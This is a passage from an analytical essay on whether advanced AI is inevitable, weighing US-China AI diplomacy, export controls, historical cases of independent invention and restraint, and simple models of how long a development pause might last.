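The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent hoped the two countries would go further in November and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would resemble Schelling's advice to buy a padlock for a business partner who can't afford one, since each country is safer if the other can tell that its own model is dangerous. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

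Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to always remain under human control. The article doesn't mention a session of the new dialogue or any result from one. Surprisingly, it also doesn't mention military decisions, although Bessent presented an understanding on them as one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his account that both leaders accepted that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

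In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more of warfare, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. An outsider could hardly check it, since an approval screen looks the same whether the officer thinks for an hour or clicks at once. It may also require little, because if Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision at Minab, American forces already met this standard when they hit the school.

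### Controls that do bind

The strictest AI rules of the same period restrict other countries. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting American AI chips from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need additional licences, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

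China has drafted its own export controls on AI technology, though the draft is not binding. Such controls can keep a country's methods from foreigners, but they don't limit what domestic laboratories develop.

A government in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to impose export controls, but a nervous government in a trust game might impose them too, as insurance against a rival it doesn't yet trust. The exceptions to the controls are more informative. Washington still lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence. A government convinced that the winner would take everything should not sell its only serious rival the means to catch up. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply chain. If Chinese leaders thought the contest would be over in two years, they would presumably buy every chip they could get. They seem to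 expect a longer contest, or they fear depending on a supplier that could cut them off, or both.

The United States also doesn't behave like the single player that the models assume. Treasury Secretary Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the Shenzhen meeting. Commerce's announcement describes the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought it was easier to build trust through farm trade than through AI or chips.

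The US government has also held back its own leading companies. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A simple version of the argument would not predict that a government would bind its own companies with no promise from China in return. However, the government restricted the use of finished models and left the companies free to train new ones. Export controls also exist to keep capabilities out of foreign hands, so the episode fits a government guarding an advantage at least as well as one trying to slow development. It does show that a government can stop a frontier developer within weeks if it wants to.

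### What leaders and the public believe

Fear of AI has not stopped the people building it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built far more capable systems.

They may think the risk is worth taking, or that somebody worse would take it in their place. Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent. In the simple two-player model from LessWrong, people who all call the danger serious can therefore differ on whether to keep to a joint pause. A player who puts the chance at 2 per cent would keep to it only if doom were more than 49 times as bad as winning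 was good. At 20 per cent, doom need only be more than four times as bad, and at 90 per cent, a loss one-eighth the size of the gain from winning would be enough.

Neither president has given figures. Berkowitz reports that Trump sees beating China as the main thing in the AI race, and Bessent told an interviewer that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi's remark about human control commits him to very little. These statements suggest that both governments treat AI mainly as a source of power that carries some dangers, but leaders also have reasons to sound more confident in public than they are.

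Ordinary Americans are more cautious. Polling that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI to wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or never to be built. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo. The institute campaigns for this position, and the wording favours it, because few people will tell a pollster that they want something built before it is safe. The question also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting. Support might be lower if it mentioned a delayed cancer drug, or asked whether America should wait while China went ahead.

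Even a large and stable majority may not change a government's policy. Voters choose between candidates on many issues at once, and a worry that ranks tenth on most people's lists rarely decides an election. The investors and companies that would lose from a slowdown care about it every day. Axios puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent, so a president who slowed the industry would risk angering many people whose pensions are invested in it. China's government doesn't face competitive elections. Many worried American voters want a slowdown that China joins, which Washington can't deliver alone, so it can easily respond to them by holding talks instead of slowing development.

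Public fear has sometimes been enough to turn a country against a valuable technology, as when Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the Chernobyl disaster. But Italy could act without a rival's agreement, and the public had just seen how dangerous a reactor could be. A visible AI disaster might have a similar effect on opinion, though a government that blamed it on a rival's system might respond by speeding up its own AI development.

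### Which game the conduct fits

| Conduct | Cost to whoever did it | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' calls for pacing | Very little | Either game |
| OpenAI's pauses | Some research time | Neither, since it had its own reasons to stop |
| US holds on Anthropic and OpenAI models | Lost sales for the companies | Neither, or a government guarding a lead |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Almost nothing | Either game; both sides gain from fewer accidents |
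| Humans in military decisions | Probably little | Neither, if both armies want this anyway |
| US limits on chips and remote access | Lost business | A prisoner's dilemma, or a trust game without trust |
| Licensed H200 sales to China | Helps a rival | Neither |

The prediction about states has held up best. By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to any binding limits on each other's frontier AI. A prisoner's dilemma would produce this result, but so would suspicion in a trust game, or indifference from governments that didn't think the danger was real. It is also still early. The first treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear tests came eighteen years after Hiroshima, although there may be much less time to agree on limits for AI.

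To tell the explanations apart, one government would have to hold back in a way the other could see and had reason to value. The other would respond in kind if the two were in a trust game, but would use the time to get ahead if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The September talks could not test this because they left out the chips that each side would need to bargain over. The companies could run a smaller version of the test. If Anthropic or OpenAI let outsiders inspect its internal progress and offered to slow by a stated amount when its rivals did the same, the rivals would have to answer a specific offer, and a refusal would be much more informative than anything they have signed so far.

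## What "inevitable" means, and what would have to be true

Even if every such offer fails and each rival able to build advanced AI builds it, that wouldn't show that its development was inevitable. The rivals might have chosen differently, separately or together, and people can often avoid an outcome that everyone expects.

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean that it will exist some day if science continues, that it will exist soon, that it will exist whatever anyone chooses, or that everyone will have it. The history of nuclear weapons shows that one such claim can be true without the others. After fission was discovered in 1938, somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but it came as early as 1945 because the American government paid for an enormous programme. Historians can still argue about whether different choices would have prevented it altogether, and most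 countries still don't have one more than eighty years later.

### The long run

The best argument that advanced AI will eventually arrive is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. They needn't aim at a particular capability, because a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. If the world banned work on superintelligence but kept improving its chips and its knowledge of the brain, the ban would become easier to break every decade.

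Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove such a ban impossible is assuming what they need to prove.

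Bostrom also attaches no dates to the conjecture. He compares the long-term future to a journey in which we may have no idea where a traveller will be after an hour but still know where she will be after five. He accepts that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time or not at all. He also does not think that people who obtain a capability must use it.

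The claim also depends on science continuing. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have ended advanced research for a very long time. Whether science continues has therefore sometimes depended on one person's judgement. Nobody who wants to prevent superintelligence wants to do so through nuclear war.

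### Inventions that several people made

*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, sets a demanding test of inevitability, which is that the same inventions would have to appear in roughly the same order if history ran again. Nobody can rerun history, so the nearest substitute is to look for people who made the same invention independently. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the method that manufacturers still use to smelt aluminium.

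William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented about 150 such cases in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. But a list of cases doesn't show how common they are. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), the economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts to measure this and tentatively put the rate of simultaneous discovery in science at 2 to 3 per cent. He put the chance that somebody reinvents a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8 per cent. At that rate, the chance within a century would be about 57 per cent.

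Merton's answer to low figures like these, as John Hedley Brooke explained in the London Review of Books, was that someone else would have made most single discoveries if the first discoverer had not published. This is plausible, because once telephones are on sale, people have little reason to invent the telephone again. But single discoveries then support the theory as well as double ones do, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

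Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives more support to the view that advanced AI is inevitable. It finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and few ideas have attracted as many well-funded teams as advanced AI has.

Even so, independent discovery shows only what happens when one inventor drops out. If ten teams each have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. That falls only to 96 per cent if one team gives up, but to zero if all ten do. Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their case is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, but it isn't evidence of what an agreement among all the companies could do.

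Discovery doesn't guarantee success either. INSEAD Knowledge describes research on "idea twins", discoveries that different people made at the same time, and suggests that one twin may fail because it appeared in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed society much faster in Europe, where printers needed only a few dozen letters instead of the thousands of characters Chinese requires.

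### Is the path of technology already fixed?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that advanced AI will come whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor. As evidence, they cite independent inventions and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish society. The two had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet when they met in 1519, both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency and tax officials. They also cite GPT-4, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

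In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that societies have often left useful technologies alone. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used carts. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to help individuals compete with automation.

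The wheel is a better example than some of Drago's critics allow. Historians often explain the Aztecs' lack of carts by their lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that the Incas had llamas, which doesn't help much because the Incas lived thousands of kilometres from the Aztecs. But he also points out that people can push carts, and the Aztecs relied heavily on human porters.

All three examples are strong evidence that technologies don't arrive on a fixed schedule, but they aren't evidence against eventual arrival, since Mexico now has wheels and engineers have learned how Roman concrete works. Drago anticipates this and objects that a claim about what will happen given unlimited time is unfalsifiable. He is right that no finite wait could refute it. The claim may still be true, but it is little help to a government choosing a policy for the next twenty years.

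Drago also notices that the Mechanize essay narrows its claim from technology in general to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. The essay excludes human cloning because it has been feasible for only about a generation, and Barnett and colleagues expect it to take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. It excludes nuclear power because other fuels can replace it. Both exclusions are reasonable, and substitutes did matter in most of the historical cases of restraint. But Drago warns that one can always decide afterwards that a technology people gave up wasn't decisive.

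The way to avoid this is to name the decisive technologies in advance, and the Mechanize essay does name nuclear weapons as a proper test. They are one case in support of the claim that a decisive technology will be developed, but they don't support the claim that everyone will have it. The essay's other examples are failed attempts by governments to control the printing press, industrial machinery and strong encryption. In each case the technology already existed, and the government was trying to stop it from spreading or to control how people used it. Those failures suggest that a finished AI model may be hard to contain, but they don't show that states would fail to prevent the first superintelligence.

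Drago's best evidence for steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power when they couldn't compete with coal, and kept paying until they could. People can therefore change which technology becomes cheap first. But governments and investors did this by building a substitute rather than refusing to build, and a country that burned less coal didn't give a rival the means to dominate it. Steering away from superintelligence in the same way would require a safer kind of AI that was nearly as useful in a contest between states. Drago hopes that powerful systems for narrow tasks and AI that assists workers could together fill that role, but admits that he can't guarantee it.

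Drago thinks AI itself arrived early because of particular choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted that it would succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, and he cites as evidence that experts' forecasts have shortened tenfold since 2020. The forecasts are weak support, because experts may have been wrong in 2020. The possibility of independent discovery also weakens his argument, since another laboratory might well have published a similar design within a few years. The choices did change the date, but nobody knows by how much.

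### How competition can choose for everyone

The Aztecs had no neighbours with carts. If they had, going without carts themselves might have lost them a war. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a general theory on this kind of pressure, which he called military–economic adaptationism in 2015. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in 2025, he presented it as a reply to the old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door, but said "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

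When a technology appears, some groups ignore it, some forbid it and some use it. If using it makes a group richer or stronger, the others have to copy that group or lose land, trade and people to it. Eventually nearly all the remaining groups use the technology, though none of them set out to make it universal and many of their members may be worse off. Farming probably spread this way. Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the typical person fell after people took up agriculture, and stayed lower until the Industrial Revolution.

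His theory also explains why historians disagree about how much control people have. Historians who study one invention closely find arguments, dead ends and accidents, while those who look at whole economies over decades find trends that hardly respond to anyone's decisions. Germany and Japan, for example, were devastated in the Second World War but returned to their pre-war path of growth within ten years. Both groups can be right, because competition removes many of the differences that individual choices make.

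For competition to make a technology inevitable, three conditions have to hold. Groups must compete so hard that falling behind does them serious harm. The technology must give its adopters an advantage soon enough to help them compete. And the losers must be able to copy the winners, or the winners must replace them. Competitive pressure, the first condition, has varied a good deal. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how countries took up twenty key technologies between 1820 and 2009, finds that adoption came in waves and argues that the pressure on states to adopt depends on how power is distributed among them.

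Today's AI meets these conditions well. Companies and armies compete hard, a better model brings in customers within weeks, and followers copy leaders within months. Superintelligence meets them less clearly. Competition rewards those who survive it, so it can't favour a machine that destroys the first state to build it, though it wouldn't stop that state from building it either. The process is also most reliable when many groups compete over several generations. Two states lead in advanced AI, and their governments can see what is happening and bargain about it. If they agreed on penalties that made racing unprofitable, competition would reward restraint.

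Dafoe's account starts with a group that already has the technology, so it explains how a technology spreads better than it explains why somebody first creates it. Vinge's series of profitable steps fills part of this gap. If competition rewards each improvement in AI, companies could arrive at superintelligence without anyone choosing it as a goal.

### Why forecasters disagree about "soon"

None of this shows when advanced AI would arrive, but many people who call it inevitable mean that it is close. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such forecasts depend more on views of history than on technical knowledge. They use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society. They divide these into a strong camp, including Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that regards this as certain, and a weak camp, including Bostrom, that regards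 it as likely. Sceptics doubt either the forecasts or the practice of forecasting so far ahead.

The two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks a new technology then takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, his most persistent critic, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like unlimited growth, so both men could fit their curves to much the same data.

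Both ways of reading history have produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that by 2025 at the latest the speed of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent. Surveys of experts may be unreliable too. Fisher and Severini note that in a survey Bostrom relied on in 2014, only 31 per cent of those asked replied, and most respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who go to conferences on machine intelligence are presumably more likely than most to expect it.

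Fisher and Severini probably understate what evidence can settle. They cite research suggesting that research effort becomes half as productive every thirteen years. To keep progress steady, the world would have to increase research effort by about 5.5 per cent a year. That is hard if all researchers are human but easy if companies can run millions of AI researchers, so the forecast depends on what AI can do, which people can measure. They also quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that systems that learn from human behaviour won't exceed human performance. Since then, researchers testing unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography that specialists had trusted for years.

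### If restraint is bound to fail

Someone might accept all these doubts and still argue that no agreement lasts for ever, so holding back is pointless. Suppose that restraint has the same chance of failing every year. With a chance of 2 per cent, it lasts n years with probability 0.98^n:

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
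| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 100 years |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 50 years |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 20 years |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 10 years |

If a restraint has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting three centuries is about one in 400, so eventual failure is nearly certain. The average delay is still 50 years, although a few very long delays pull that figure up, and half of such restraints would fail within about 34 years. A person who says "it will happen anyway" and one who says "we can put it off for decades" could both be describing the second row.

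The yearly risk that restraint fails is unlikely to stay the same. Better algorithms would make cheating easier, and if the risk started at 2 per cent and doubled every decade, the average delay would shrink to about 21 years. But habits, inspectors and safer alternatives could also make restraint more secure over time. If the risk halved every decade, restraint would have about a two in three chance of never failing, so even a risk that recurs for ever doesn't make failure certain if it shrinks fast enough.

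The value of a delay depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now living will die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he recommends in many cases moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

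To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that a safe superintelligence would let a person live another 400 years and that building it now carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. If it is built now, she can expect 320 more years on average. If waiting ten years halves the risk, and she has a 90 per cent chance of living that long, she can expect about 334. If waiting fifty years cuts the risk to 1 per cent, but she has only a 30 per cent chance of living that long, she can expect about 160. She would therefore benefit from a short delay but not a long one.

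The result changes completely if future generations count. Delaying superintelligence by fifty years would make little difference to them, but they would lose everything if it killed everyone, so the delay would be well worth it if it cut that risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Bostrom accepts that his analysis is partial. According to a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to study timing from this impersonal point of view as well, but left it out because the paper was already long. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe may kill him before he turns 65. He is one of the existing people whose interests the paper considers, and he evidently rates the risk of going ahead much higher, or the promised centuries of life much lower, than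 its argument requires.

A delay is also worth little if nobody uses it. If researchers learned nothing about controlling AI in fifty years, the risk would be the same as at the start, and the only benefit would be whatever people gained from the extra decades of ordinary life.

### When the belief makes itself true

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This could happen in a trust game. In the worked example, where the winner's advantage (W) is 1 and the loss from catastrophe (C) is 6, a state that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival racing should pause. If speeches and newspaper articles about an unstoppable race raise that estimate to 70 per cent, the state should race. When the rival notices, it has reason to race too, which makes both governments seem to have been right to expect a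 race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, believing that advanced AI is inevitable doesn't change how the states act toward each other, because they would race anyway. If both states fear catastrophe enough to pause even when the other races, the belief is false.

In a trust game, a government's choice depends on whether it believes its rival will race now. A government could be sure that somebody will build superintelligence by 2200 and still expect its rival to keep a pause next year. Calling both eventual development and an immediate race "inevitable" makes it easy to infer the second from the first without new evidence, and that inference undermines the trust a pause needs.

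Drago argues that Mechanize uses belief in inevitability to recruit engineers, telling them that automation is coming anyway so that they will help bring it about. He adds that nobody who thought an outcome inevitable would need to work for it. That isn't quite fair, because someone can be certain of an outcome and still work to make it happen sooner, and Barnett and colleagues openly present the choice as one between hastening automation and waiting for others to do it. But if engineers can change when automation arrives, those who join Mechanize are responsible for the change in timing. If very few people can advance frontier AI, as Drago believes, each of them may change the timing noticeably.

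Rejecting the belief that advanced AI is inevitable doesn't make every kind of restraint possible. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe warned against giving people who want to shape history a naive model of what they can change, because they may waste their effort where competition will fully counteract it. He advised them to look for places where their effort would have lasting effects.

Expecting an agreement to fail one day needn't undermine it either. An agreement with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year has a 98 per cent chance of continuing, far above the 35 per cent that the repeated prisoner's dilemma required. The comparison holds only if no state can win the whole contest with a single breach.
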